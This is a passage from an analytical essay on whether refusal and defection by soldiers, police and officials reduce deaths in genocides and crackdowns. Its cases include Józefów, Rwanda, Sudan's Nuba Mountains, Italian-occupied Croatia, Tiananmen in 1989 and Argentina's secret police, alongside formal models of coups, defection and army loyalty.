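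The historian David Kitterman reached a similar conclusion in *Those Who Said "No!"* (1988), a study of dozens of documented refusals by German soldiers, police and SS men. Some men appealed to conscience or military law, while others pleaded weak nerves or asked for a transfer. He found no one who was executed for refusing, and most suffered nothing worse than a reprimand, a threat or a new posting.

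The lieutenant who objected at Józefów told Trapp that he would take no part in future actions against Jews without an explicit order. Trapp protected him, and the battalion passed such orders to the lieutenant's deputy instead. The lieutenant returned to Hamburg in November 1942 and was later promoted. Other men fared worse. One got extra guard duty and no promotion, and a vengeful officer assigned another to a firing squad because that man had not yet shot anyone.

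Klaus Hornig, a police officer and trained lawyer, was punished much more severely than others who refused. In 1941 he refused to have his men shoot Soviet prisoners of war and told them they did not have to obey an illegal order. The SS and police authorities charged him with undermining morale, and he was a prisoner in Buchenwald when the war ended. His case is a reason not to read too much into the leniency shown to others. A policeman who said he was too weak to shoot had not challenged the order and was easy to replace, but Hornig had given a whole unit a reason to refuse.

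### Rwanda, 1994

In Rwanda, the killers threatened people who refused to join them and murdered some of those who refused. Even so, most Hutu men do not seem to have taken part in the violence against the Tutsi minority. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated in 2004 that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in attacks meant to kill or seriously injure civilians. That is 14 to 17 percent of adult Hutu men, if nearly all the attackers were men. Rwanda's community courts later tried about a million people, but roughly two-thirds of their cases were about looted or damaged property.

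By Straus's figures, more than four in five adult Hutu men took no part in the killing. Yet at least half a million Tutsi died in about a hundred days, perhaps three-quarters of the Tutsi in Rwanda. Not all the men who stayed out were necessarily refusers, since some may never have been asked to join in. But it is hard to find better evidence that widespread abstention can fail to protect people.

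Straus also interviewed 210 convicted killers, whose most common explanation was pressure from other Hutu. Like the German policemen, they had an obvious motive to excuse themselves this way, though in Rwanda the threats were real. Some men avoided killing by hiding, paying a fine or bribe, or joining a group and hanging back. One man's absence made little difference when dozens of attackers surrounded a house, and soldiers and militiamen did a disproportionate share of the killing.

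Refusal by people in charge had more effect, though usually not for long. On 12 April, ten senior army officers publicly called for an end to the killing. One of them, Marcel Gatsinzi, had become the army's acting chief of staff five days earlier. The government replaced him within days with an officer who supported the war on the Tutsi.

In Butare, a prefecture in southern Rwanda, the prefect, Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, kept large-scale killing from spreading for nearly two weeks, and Tutsi from other regions fled there. The government dismissed him in mid-April. On 19 April the interim president came to Butare and urged its people to "work", which many listeners understood to mean kill. Soldiers arrived from outside, and the massacres that followed were among the worst in the country. Habyalimana was also killed. His refusal gave people time to escape to Burundi, but it also drew others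 to an area he could not protect.

In the commune of Giti, the mayor, Édouard Sebushumba, stopped the killing from taking hold, and the Rwandan Patriotic Front, the mainly Tutsi rebel army, arrived before the government could replace him. The prefect of Butare also refused to take part, but the rebels did not reach Butare in time.

### How forty-three atrocities ended

If refusal often stopped mass killing, it ought to show up in how large atrocities end. *How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) examined all 43 cases since 1945 in which governments or other armed groups killed at least 50,000 civilians, and found three kinds of ending.

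| Ending | Cases | What happened | How refusal could have contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 16 | The perpetrators achieved their aims | It may have slowed the killing |
| Strategic shift | 16 | They kept power but turned to other methods | It may have made killing too costly |
| Defeat | 11 | Armed opponents defeated them | Deserters may have weakened them or joined the other side |

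In the 16 atrocities that ended as planned, enough men went on killing for as long as their leaders wanted. These atrocities lasted 3.9 years on average, compared with 7.3 for the rest, according to the World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology*.

The dataset has no variable for refusal by the perpetrators' own forces. Tufts University's *Introducing the case studies* lists variables for military defeat, changes of leader and shifts that domestic actors influenced, so a refusal could be recorded under one of these. The closest label is "Domestic Moderates", which Tufts applies to Sudan and Burundi, but it can cover politicians and officers who argued for a different policy without disobeying anyone.

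None of the case notes on Cambodia, Somalia, Guatemala, Darfur and Sudan's second civil war attributes the end of the atrocities mainly to refusal by the killers. Several describe soldiers or militias turning against their leaders, often with bad results for civilians.

Defectors helped to end the killing in Cambodia, but it took a foreign army to stop it. They had fled to escape the Khmer Rouge's purges of its own ranks, and some of those who reached Vietnam asked for military help. Vietnam then invaded and took the capital in January 1979.

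In Guatemala, officers who objected to how the army was killing civilians helped make the killing worse. Tufts University's *Guatemala* describes junior officers who thought that indiscriminate violence was driving people to the rebels. In March 1982 they helped install General Efraín Ríos Montt as ruler. Under him the army carried out a better-organised campaign against Mayan villages, and the killing peaked that year. The army also forced local men to join civil patrols, some of which killed people from their own ethnic group.

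In Sudan, rulers repeatedly found new killers when the old ones became unreliable. From 1997 the government paid local leaders and their militias to secure the southern oilfields. Most of the militia commanders defected to the rebels in 1999 and 2000, which hurt the government considerably but did not protect the people living in the oilfields. Tufts University reports that the government then sent its own troops and northern militias instead, and they drove out another 130,000 people and caused many thousands of deaths.

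Disloyal troops can also give a government a reason to kill. Southern soldiers in Sudan's army mutinied in 1992 and helped rebels who nearly captured the city of Juba. African Arguments' *How Genocides End* (2008) describes the massacres that followed as retaliation and an attempt to secure the city.

### The Nuba Mountains, where refusal may have helped

The most promising counterexample in the case notes is the Sudanese government's campaign against the Nuba, a group of peoples in the centre of the country. In 1992 the government declared a jihad in the region. It planned to move the entire population of the area in revolt, 500,000 people, out of the mountains, and by late that year it had moved about a third of them. By the government's own figures, 60,000 to 70,000 Nuba were killed between May 1992 and February 1993. In 1993 the government scaled back the removals and transferred the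 officials most committed to them.

SSRC's *Averting Genocide in the Nuba Mountains, Sudan* describes resistance at almost every level of the campaign:

- Some foreign volunteers reportedly refused to fight when they discovered that many of the Nuba were Muslims.
- The army depended on Nuba soldiers, whose discontent grew as they heard about the atrocities, and the authorities arrested 101 Nuba officers and policemen on suspicion of planning a mutiny.
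- The region's most senior cleric refused to issue a religious ruling in support of the campaign.
- The vice-president, who was leading the military offensive, seems to have opposed the removals.

The campaign's organisers got around much of this resistance. The governor pressed another cleric, who also refused at first but eventually wrote the ruling. An official appointed by the vice-president agreed a ceasefire and froze the removals, but the governor sent him on a pilgrimage to Mecca and restarted them.

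The organisers couldn't overcome the rebel army. At Tullishi Mountain, 970 rebels held out for four months in a campaign that involved more than 40,000 troops at its height. The SSRC essay names the rebels' resistance and the divisions among Sudan's rulers as the two critical reasons that the Nuba survived. Tufts University calls resistance "perhaps the most decisive factor". Both accounts come from the work of Alex de Waal, a specialist on Sudan, so neither independently confirms the other. But scattered refusals probably could not have saved the Nuba if the government army had taken the mountains in a month. The rebels held out long enough for the divisions in the government to affect the campaign. Even then, government forces went on burning villages and killing people for years.

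Senior officers may have done more good a few years earlier by lobbying. In the late 1980s the army's headquarters opposed the government's use of tribal militias, which had been massacring civilians in southern Sudan. As a compromise, the government paid the militias salaries and put them under army command, and their raids never returned to the earlier level. Tufts University also credits local truces, rebel advances and foreign aid workers, and notes that the militias had already ravaged the places they could reach. How much the officers contributed to the decline is uncertain, but their lobbying probably saved more people than any individual soldier's refusal to fire.

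### Armies that held the ground

The Italian army in the Second World War is a stronger counterexample. In August 1942 Germany asked Italy to hand over the Jews in the part of Croatia that Italian troops occupied, and Benito Mussolini wrote that he had no objection. His generals and diplomats then stalled for months over citizenship and procedure, and interned the Jews under Italian guard. Italian commanders also stopped French police from deporting Jews from south-eastern France.

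The Italian officers refused by deliberately stalling, which protected thousands of people for as long as the Italians stayed. After Italy surrendered in September 1943, German forces moved in and began hunting for Jews. By then many had fled or hidden, so the delay saved lives. The officers had mixed motives, including pride and, later, the thought that Germany might lose. They were not generally reluctant to harm civilians. In Slovenia, the same army burned villages and shot hostages.

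In Denmark, a much shorter delay was enough for most Jews to escape. A German official leaked the plan to arrest the country's roughly 7,800 Jews before German police tried to carry it out in October 1943. Danish police helped many Jews leave or did nothing to stop them, German patrols at sea made little effort to catch them, and more than 7,000 reached Sweden. The same lax enforcement would have saved far fewer people in Lublin, which was not a short boat trip from a neutral country.

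In these cases, unlike at Józefów, those who refused controlled the territory. Trapp's reluctant men could only decline to take part themselves, but the Italian army could keep the killers out of a whole region. An officer who commands the only troops in an area can delay a massacre until his superiors send someone else. A civilian official can sometimes do the same. The prefect of Butare delayed the killing for nearly two weeks, and the Italian army did so for more than a year.

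### Massacres that never happened

All this evidence may underrate refusal, because the most successful refusals leave no massacre to study. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) notes that critics have faulted existing genocide datasets for leaving out failed and prevented attempts. Conley and Hazlett's threshold of 50,000 deaths worsens this problem. Suppose 60 governments had set out to kill on that scale, and in 17 cases commanders refused early enough to keep the toll below the threshold. The list would contain only the other 43, and refusal would seem never to have worked even though it had succeeded more than a quarter of the time.

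Cases in which a president dropped a plan because he expected soldiers or police to refuse would be even harder to find. He has little reason to record the plan, and generals who talked him out of it may prefer to keep quiet while he remains in office.

The objection is much weaker for campaigns that have already begun. If soldiers had stopped an atrocity after 60,000 deaths, it would be on Conley and Hazlett's list, and the soldiers' refusal ought to appear in the account of how it ended. After a regime falls, its former officers also have strong reasons to publicise any massacre they prevented. German defendants and their lawyers spent decades searching for evidence of disobedience. They found men who had avoided serving in firing squads, and a few officers who had protected particular groups of people for a time, but no case in which refusal had stopped the wider campaign.

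## How enforcers raise or lower the death toll in crackdowns

Refusal is more likely to save lives in a crackdown on protest than in a campaign of extermination. A ruler facing a crowd may have only days to find willing troops, and he usually needs them in the capital, in public view. Governments seem to have carried out mass killings less often when a peaceful movement won over part of the armed forces. However, enforcers can also kill without orders, and the officer who replaces a reluctant commander may be more violent.

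### Defections in 308 uprisings

*Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth, 2018) examined 308 uprisings between 1955 and 2013 that aimed to overthrow a government, secede or drive out a foreign power. Governments carried out mass killings during 92 of the 135 mainly violent uprisings (68 percent) and 40 of the 173 mainly nonviolent ones (23 percent). When a nonviolent movement won defections from the armed forces, the estimated odds of a mass killing fell by "as much as 88%". Like Stephan and Chenoweth's figure for success, this one applies to odds, so defections could lower a nonviolent movement's chance of suffering a mass killing from 30 percent to about 5 percent.

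Perkoski and Chenoweth report no margin of error for this estimate, and "as much as" suggests it is the largest of several. Suppose, for illustration of how wide the margin might be, that 60 of the nonviolent movements had won defections and 3 of those had suffered mass killings, compared with 37 of the other 113. The odds of a mass killing would then be 89 percent lower for movements with defections, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 63 to 97 percent. Three more mass killings among the 60 would bring the estimate down to 77 percent.

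Perkoski and Chenoweth also don't specify the comparison group for the 88 percent figure. If they are comparing peaceful movements that won defections with other peaceful movements, defections make a huge difference. If they are comparing them with violent uprisings, cutting the odds by 88 percent would lower the chance of a mass killing from 68 percent to about 20 percent. The chance for nonviolent movements in general is 23 percent, so defections would have added almost no protection. Perkoski and Chenoweth describe defections as amplifying the protection that nonviolence gives, which favours the first reading.

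Perkoski and Chenoweth also tested which factors helped most to predict mass killings, by fitting their models to the years up to 1999 and checking them against later years. The most useful predictor was a mass killing in the previous five years, while a nonviolent movement with defections ranked ninth. They suggest that a government whose forces have recently carried out a mass killing has more reason to expect them to do it again.

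### Whether defections prevent killing

The pattern would also appear if soldiers mostly defected where a massacre was unlikely anyway. Suppose defections have no effect on whether a government commits a mass killing. Half of all peaceful movements face an army recruited from the same towns as the protesters, with a 60 percent chance of defections and a 10 percent chance of a mass killing. The other half face a more hostile army, with a 10 percent chance of defections and a 36 percent chance of a mass killing. Overall, 23 percent of the movements suffer mass killings, as in the real data, and the odds of a mass killing are 59 percent lower for movements that win defections than for those that don't.

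Sorting of this kind could therefore explain a good part of the 88 percent, though it would have to be more extreme to explain all of it. Killing may also prevent defections by ending a movement before its members have time to win any soldiers over. Perkoski and Chenoweth warn against inferring causation from their results.

Some rulers never order a massacre because they expect soldiers or police to refuse, which creates an error in the other direction. The movements they face are counted as having stayed safe without defections, so defections look less useful than they are.

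Serbia in October 2000 offers good evidence that refusal itself can lower the death toll. Several hundred thousand people came to Belgrade to demand that President Slobodan Milošević accept his election defeat. According to Perkoski and Chenoweth, police and soldiers had orders to fire on them and refused, often explaining that unarmed fellow citizens posed little threat. The student movement Otpor had spent years building ties with the police and soldiers. Milošević's government was evidently willing to kill civilians, since its forces had killed thousands of Albanians in Kosovo the year before. But the refusal was narrow, because it protected protesters in Belgrade after no similar refusal had stopped the killings in Kosovo. A crackdown in Belgrade might also have killed dozens of people rather than a thousand, in which case the refusal saved lives but did not prevent a mass killing.

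Defections that split an army can plausibly raise the death toll, because civilians fare much worse in armed uprisings. For Syria, Perkoski and Chenoweth cite 2,019 deaths between March and August 2011, when the protests were mainly peaceful, and 8,195 in the first half of 2012. In between, large numbers of soldiers deserted, and some formed armed groups to fight the government. Their departure left the army with the men more willing to shoot, and their weapons helped turn a protest movement into a rebellion. The government's brutality was pushing protesters to take up arms anyway.

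### General Xu and the 38th Group Army

The most famous refusal in Beijing in 1989 did not limit the killing and may have made it worse. Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles from the city. On 17 May, after students had occupied Tiananmen Square for weeks, China's paramount leader, Deng Xiaoping, decided to impose martial law. Xu refused to lead his troops into the city. A six-hour recording of his secret trial in March 1990 surfaced in late 2025. Three historians of the protests considered it authentic or had no reason to doubt it, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025).

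On the afternoon of 18 May, Xu came to the Beijing Military Region's headquarters straight from hospital, where he had just passed a kidney stone. His superiors wanted 15,000 men in Beijing by 20 May, with weapons, ammunition and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, according to a transcript of the trial, Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025). Xu asked what "other weapons" meant and was told heavy machine guns.

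He then told them he disagreed, saying the protests were a political problem that needed a political solution. If the government had to use force, he said, the police should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He argued that soldiers would meet good and bad people mixed together, without the clear lines of a war. Xu also suggested that the country's leaders discuss the order more widely, perhaps in the legislature. He said his superiors had appointed him and could dismiss him.

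Xu refused less than his reputation suggests. He told the court he had thought the army should carry out the order as a unit, but was unwilling to take part himself. Under pressure from his superiors, he telephoned the order to the 38th's political commissar and left others to decide who would command. His lawyer called this "passive non-execution" and contrasted it with obstructing the troops.

In *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, Torigian (2026) also reports from the recording that Xu's fellow officers persuaded him on 19 May to lead the army after all, and that he began giving instructions on how to prepare. None of them knew that Yang Shangkun, a vice-chairman of the commission that controls the armed forces, had decided the previous night to strip Xu of his command. The court later sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

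The recording does not establish how directly Xu challenged the order itself. Prosecution witnesses said he had insisted that the state, not the Communist Party, should issue such an order. Xu denied this. Torigian thinks he did mention the legislature but probably never questioned the party's right to command. This matters because an officer who calls an order illegitimate gives every other officer a reason to refuse it, whereas asking to be excused does not. Xu received the order orally and in person, and the historian Wu Renhua suggests that the leadership may have summoned commanders one by one to stop them from sharing their doubts.

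The 38th Group Army set out without its former commander, but on 20 May crowds stopped it and other units from reaching the centre of Beijing, and commanders pulled their troops back to the outskirts. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) describes how the 38th's officers then had to assemble, condemn their former commander and pledge obedience. On 3 June the troops received orders to take Tiananmen Square by early next morning "at any cost". The New York Times reports that the 38th, under its new commander, became notorious for shooting bystanders as well as people who resisted. Estimates of civilians killed in Beijing that night range from hundreds to thousands, so it is uncertain whether the crackdown reached the threshold for a mass killing.

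Xu's refusal may have increased that number in two ways. It alarmed party elders, who eventually mobilised between 180,000 and 250,000 troops instead of the planned 50,000, though the failure on 20 May must also have been a reason for the increase. It also meant that the 38th's new commanders had to prove their loyalty. Xu's former driver, Liu Jianguo, recalls in Radio Free Asia's *Former PLA Military Driver Recalls 38th Army Commander's Massacre Rebellion* that they carried out the crackdown "with particular resolve", after worrying that everyone would lose their medals because of Xu's defiance. Liu is a single witness and took no part in the commanders' discussions. The 38th might have killed as many people under Xu, because residents fiercely resisted its advance through Muxidi, a district west of the square.

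Many people in Beijing believed that the 38th Army had refused to fire. The Harvard Crimson reported that, a few days after the massacre, residents at Muxidi brought buns, eggs and cigarettes to soldiers who said they belonged to the 38th.

Xu Feng, a less well-known officer, may have done more good. His 116th Division of the 39th Group Army was supposed to push towards the square on the night of 3 June. When he learned of the bloodshed, he kept his men in the eastern suburbs and pretended that their radio had broken. Li Xiaoming, who operated the division's radar, told Jacobs and Buckley that he still remembered the frantic calls to find out where the division was.

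Xu Feng's troops stayed out of the worst of the fighting because nobody could replace him that night, but other units reached the square, so he didn't save the protesters there. Xu Qinxian objected more than two weeks before the killing, passed on the order and gave up his command, which gave the leadership plenty of time to replace him. Seven retired generals who signed a letter calling for a peaceful solution had even less effect, since they had no troops to withhold. To limit the violence, Xu Qinxian would probably have had to keep control of his army and either hold it back or persuade other commanders to hold back theirs, but by his own account he tried neither.

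### Violence that nobody ordered

Many soldiers in Beijing had to decide for themselves whether to shoot at people. Chinese leaders approved live fire about half past nine or ten that night, according to Wu, and the instruction went down the chain of command by word of mouth. It didn't make clear whether soldiers should fire into the air or into the crowd, and it probably never reached some units. Wang Yongli, who was riding with the 38th, described soldiers shaking with fear and rage as people attacked their vehicles with bricks and iron bars. They fired into the air at first and then at people, although "no one said to shoot". A police assessment noted that the forces lacked tear gas, shields and helmets, so they had few ways to defend themselves without killing.

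It is hard to say whether these men exceeded their orders. Jacobs and Buckley report that few officers wanted direct responsibility for firing on civilians, and a vague order lets a commander get the result he wants while blaming his men for it.

*The commander's dilemma* (Hoover Green, 2016) offers a more general explanation of why enforcers commit violence that their leaders never asked for. Hoover Green argues that the commander of an armed group needs people who will use violence without hesitation. Training and combat make recruits more willing to kill enemy soldiers, but also more violent in general. Some of that violence can threaten the group's survival, for instance by driving civilians to the other side, so the commander also has to restrain the recruits he has taught to kill.

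Rewards and punishments only partly restrain fighters, because a commander can punish only the violence he finds out about, and much of it happens when frightened or angry men are out of his sight. Hoover Green argues that restraint also requires political education, formal instruction in what the fighting is for and what conduct the cause allows. Fighters who share their commander's aims are more likely to respect his limits when nobody is watching.

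Hoover Green tests this by comparing how often observers reported rape by different rebel groups around the world, and by studying the armed groups in El Salvador's civil war of 1980 to 1992. Rape is a useful measure because commanders often gain little from it, though some have encouraged or ordered it. She describes the support from these tests as preliminary. Oppenheim and Weintraub (2011), in *Learning How Not to Fire a Gun*, likewise argue that political training reduces killings of civilians.

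El Salvador's rebels put much more effort into political education than the army did. After the war, a UN-sponsored truth commission attributed about 85 percent of the complaints it received to government forces and their allies, and about 5 percent to the rebels. That fits Hoover Green's argument, but other differences between the two sides could also explain the gap. The army killed many civilians because its commanders wanted them dead, while the rebels depended on villagers for food and recruits.

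Political education also restrains soldiers only as far as their commanders want restraint. The troops waiting outside Beijing studied Deng's speeches for about ten days and were taught that a subversive minority was behind the protests. Li recalls that his unit was told not to fire the first shot at students. On 3 June the leadership dropped that instruction but kept the rest of the teaching.

### Who joins the secret police

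Torture and abduction repel many officers, so those who do this work tend to have something to gain from it. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel studied who did it in Argentina, where the army's Intelligence Battalion 601 directed the abduction, torture and killing of thousands of people between 1975 and 1983. They compiled records on all 4,287 officers who had graduated from the army's academy between 1947 and 1975, of whom 152 served in the battalion.

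Argentina's army promoted officers on merit and pushed out those it had repeatedly passed over. Cadets who graduated near the bottom of their class rarely became generals, and many had to retire early. Scharpf and Gläßel score each officer's graduation rank with this formula:

score = 100 × (rank − 1) / (class size − 1)

Each cadet's score is the percentage of classmates who ranked higher, so the best cadet scores 0 and the worst scores 100. An otherwise average infantry officer had an estimated 2.5 percent chance of serving in the battalion after finishing at the top of the class (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 4 percent) and a 9 percent chance after finishing at the bottom (5 to 14 percent).

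Career pressure explains this pattern well. Officers could ask each year for a posting to a particular unit, and those with good prospects had little reason to choose one whose work was so unpleasant. A man facing early retirement could use the posting to show his loyalty. On average, officers who served in the battalion stayed in the army 16 months longer than comparable colleagues and reached a higher final rank. The battalion's commanders also tended to put the weakest graduates in the department whose task forces carried out the kidnappings and killings. In *The Secret Police Playbook*, an essay on their 2026 book, Scharpf and Gläßel conclude that a regime can staff such a unit without recruiting fanatics. Freedom from career pressure may also have made it easier for some German reservists at Józefów to refuse to shoot, since two of those who refused said they didn't need a career in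 the police.

Career pressure leaves a lot unexplained, however. Even at the bottom of the class, more than nine in ten officers never joined the battalion. Conduct at the academy also counted towards an officer's final grade, so a low class rank may partly reflect indiscipline rather than low ability.

The Argentine data show who joined and what they gained from it, but not how many people each man tortured or killed, or whether he exceeded his orders. They are therefore much stronger evidence on why a ruler can find willing torturers than on whether those men raise the death toll. Scharpf and Gläßel suggest that poorly qualified agents are worse at identifying a regime's real opponents, which would put more innocent people in danger, but they don't test this. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, note that some recent studies link secret police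 surveillance to less physical abuse. A government that knows who its opponents are may have less reason to terrorise everyone else.

### When discretion saves lives and when it costs them

A simple formula shows how refusal and excess can offset each other:

deaths = *N* × [1 − *r*(1 − *s*)] × (1 + *e*)

Here *N* is the number of people who would die if every enforcer followed orders exactly. A share *r* of the enforcers refuse, and the ruler replaces a share *s* of the refusers. The people who do the killing exceed their orders by a proportion *e*.

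If a fifth of the enforcers refuse and nobody replaces them, deaths fall to 80 percent of *N*. The rest would have to kill 25 percent more people than ordered to bring the toll back to *N*. If the ruler replaces nine-tenths of those who refuse, deaths fall only to 98 percent of *N*. If those doing the killing then kill 10 percent more people than ordered, the toll rises to about 108 percent of *N*, higher than if everyone had obeyed.

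Refusal therefore lowers the toll most when *s* is small. That is likely when those who refuse, like Xu Feng, control troops whom the ruler can't replace in time, or when so many units refuse together that he has nobody else to send. It also helps if those who refuse stay out of the fighting, because deserters who take up arms may start a war in which more civilians die.

Excess killing is more likely when orders are vague, when frightened soldiers have only rifles, and when commanders can't see what their men are doing or don't mind. Refusal may also increase it, because the enforcers who drop out are usually the more restrained ones, and an officer who replaces a disgraced predecessor has a reason to be harsh.

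A ruler who expects soldiers or police to refuse may send fewer of them (a smaller *N*), or none if he never gives the order. Deng's government doubted some of its troops in May 1989, but it had enough time and soldiers to send several times as many.

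## How guarding against one kind of disloyalty affects the others

Rulers decide who becomes an officer, how many separate forces to keep and how well to arm each of them, usually with a particular kind of disloyalty in mind. These decisions connect the three roles because a force built to resist coups may be more willing to fire on a crowd or kill villagers, and soldiers who would hold back from both may be the ones most able to remove the ruler.

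### An army that can outlive its ruler

Rulers face what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, in which an army strong enough to defeat rebels or a hostile crowd is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, thinks this leaves out a second danger, which he calls defection, where the army declines to fight off an uprising or a rebellion. He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because those armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have little reason to prevent one.

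In his model, the ruler expects a challenge from outsiders, such as rebels or a mass movement, and chooses between two kinds of army. A competent army promotes officers on merit and fights well. In a personalist army, officers owe their careers to the ruler. Such an army fights less well, but its officers can expect nothing if he falls. The army finds out how much it values the ruler, then either stays loyal, stages a coup or defects.

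The article's appendix, Paine's *Supporting Information for “Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma”*, gives the conditions for each choice. In simpler notation than his, they depend on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a loyal army defeats the outsiders, which is higher for a competent army.
- *v* is what keeping the present ruler is worth to the army, on a scale where ruling the country itself is worth 1.
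- *t* is what life under the outsiders is worth to a competent army. For a personalist army it is 0.
- *k* is the share of *t* that a competent army keeps if it fights the outsiders and loses.
- *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a coup works. An army that stages one ends up in power with probability *ap*.

Defection gives a competent army *t* for certain. Loyalty gives it *pv* + (1 − *p*)*kt*, and a coup gives it *ap* + (1 − *ap*)*kt*. It therefore chooses loyalty over defection if *v* is at least *t*[(1 − *k*)/*p* + *k*], and over a coup if *v* is at least *a* + (1 − *a*)*kt*. A personalist army has nothing to gain from defecting, so it stays loyal if *v* is at least *a*.

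Suppose that *p* is 0.8 for the competent army and 0.6 for the personalist one, *a* is 0.4, *k* is 0.5, and *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The outsiders are moderates who would leave the army much as it is, so *t* is 0.8. A coup would be worth about 0.59 to the competent army, less than the 0.8 from defecting, so if it is disloyal it will defect. It stays loyal only if *v* is at least 0.9, which happens 55 percent of the time. The ruler needs the army both to stay loyal and to win, so he survives with probability 0.55 × 0.8, or 44 percent. The personalist army is less likely to win, but it stays loyal 80 percent of the time, so it gives him a better chance of surviving, 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent.

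If the outsiders are instead revolutionaries who would disband the army and put its officers on trial, so that *t* is 0.1, defection is no longer attractive and the competent army stays loyal 78.5 percent of the time. The ruler's chance of survival rises to 63 percent with the competent army and remains 48 percent with the personalist army. Paine expects rulers to choose competence only in this narrow case, when a radical movement threatens everyone at the top of the regime.

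The ruler who faces moderates raises his risk of a coup by choosing a personalist army. With these numbers, that army stages a coup 20 percent of the time, while the competent army would never have staged one because it preferred to defect. Protesters lose more than the ruler does. A professional army might have stood aside and let them win peacefully, but now they face officers who will fall with the ruler.

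A rich ruler can afford both kinds of force. Paine uses Iraq as an example, drawing on work by the political scientist Lisa Blaydes. During the oil boom of the 1970s and 1980s, the army grew from about 50,000 men in 1968 to almost a million in 1988, and the ruling party built up the Republican Guard and a militia alongside it. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, retreating soldiers mutinied and joined uprisings that almost brought down Saddam Hussein. The Republican Guard, which had much to lose if he fell, crushed the uprisings. Under the sanctions that followed, Saddam increasingly picked officers from around his home town, Tikrit, even though this made the army less effective. Paine thinks a shortage of money explains the change, but the mutiny would have given Saddam a reason to prefer loyalists even if he had still been rich.

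### When a dangerous enemy makes soldiers loyal

Other theorists expect a strong enemy to discourage an army from staging a coup. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, point out that a general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies. The general gains from a coup only if it succeeds and he then defeats whoever was threatening the old government, at home or abroad.

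In their model, let *s* be the strength of the army, *T* the strength of the enemy, and 1 the strength of the forces that guard the ruler. A coup succeeds with probability *s*/(*s* + 1), and the army defeats the enemy with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). The general's position under the present ruler is worth *b* to him, on a scale where ruling is worth 1, and attempting a coup costs him *c*. He stays loyal if

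*T* ≥ (*s*/*c*) × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)]

McMahon and Slantchev's graphs set *b* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.3. With those values, a general whose army is three times as strong as the ruler's guards stays loyal only if the enemy's strength, *T*, is at least 2. When *T* is 1, a coup is worth 0.26 to him and loyalty 0.19, so he rebels. When *T* is 4, a coup is worth 0.02 and loyalty 0.11, so he stays loyal. If the ruler enlarges the army to four times the strength of the guards, the general stays loyal only if *T* is at least 3.3.

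In this model, a ruler who knows how strong the enemy is will therefore never face a coup, because he can keep the army just weak enough that a coup is not worth attempting. McMahon and Slantchev give the example of Muammar Qaddafi, who had taken power in a coup himself and deliberately limited the strength of Libya's army. Guarding against the army's potential disloyalty in this way leaves the country poorly defended. Coups happen when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the danger may pay for a large army that has little to fight and is strong enough to remove him.

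The evidence that a serious and visible threat disciplines soldiers is mixed. Researchers have found that coups are rarer during wars and international crises, as the model predicts, though soldiers at the front also have fewer opportunities to plot. Mali's army, however, overthrew the president in March 2012 during a Tuareg rebellion.

McMahon and Slantchev also disagree with Paine about competence. In their model, the ruler always hires the ablest general available and controls him by limiting his resources, because ability has no drawback for the ruler and weapons are expensive. But the model assumes that the general gets nothing if the enemy wins. If officers can expect to keep their jobs under the next government, ability does have a drawback, because the ablest officers may have the best prospects there.

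This difference also determines whether a stronger enemy makes an army more or less loyal. In the numerical example above, suppose the moderates become strong enough to cut the competent army's chance of beating them from 0.8 to 0.5. Its probability of staying loyal falls from 55 to 40 percent, because fighting for the ruler is more likely to end in defeat. Suppose instead that the revolutionaries become equally strong, and that their strength also lowers *a* from 0.4 to 0.2 by making it harder to keep power after a coup. The same army's probability of staying loyal rises from 78.5 to 88 percent. McMahon and Slantchev describe the case of an army facing destruction, and Paine adds the case of an army that can come to terms with the other side.

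Protest leaders who want the army to stand aside therefore have good reason to promise officers a future, even though this may leave the new government with generals it can't control.

### Forces built against coups and the people they police

Rulers have good reason to worry about coups, which caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures that McMahon and Slantchev cite. One way to prevent coups is to choose commanders from a group that the regime favours. In the example with an army of strength 3, raising *b* from 0.25 to 0.35 means that an enemy of strength 1, instead of 2, is enough to keep the general loyal. Another way is to divide the security forces. De Bruin found that coups fail more often against rulers who have rival forces.

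Both measures may make life more dangerous for civilians. Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, argues that a ruler has to choose which threat to organise his security services against. He needs several competing services recruited from a narrow section of society to protect himself from coups, but a single service with agents and informants throughout the population to control popular unrest. She expects rulers to build the type suited to the threat that worries them most when they take power.

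In her account, divided and narrowly recruited services use more violence for two reasons. The first is that they know less about the population, because competing agencies don't share what they learn and agents from one region or ethnic group have few contacts outside it. A service that can't identify the three people organising a strike may arrest or shoot thirty. The second is that members of these services have more to gain from violence, since each agency wants to impress the ruler, and weaker ties to the people they hurt. Greitens (2013), in *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism*, the dissertation behind the book, writes that under unified services with good informants "citizens relinquish their privacy, but less often their lives". Such services can find opponents early and threaten them quietly.

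Her main cases are three anti-communist dictatorships in Asia, and she extends the argument to others, including Chile.

| Regime | Internal security services | State violence |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | One lead agency, with firm coordination after 1955 | Thousands killed in the early years, almost no executions in the last two decades |
| Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos | Several overlapping agencies | Rose steadily |
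| South Korea | Divided under Park Chung Hee, unified under Chun Doo-hwan | Rose and fell, and varied by region |
| Chile under Augusto Pinochet | Divided until 1977, unified afterwards | High at first, then lower |

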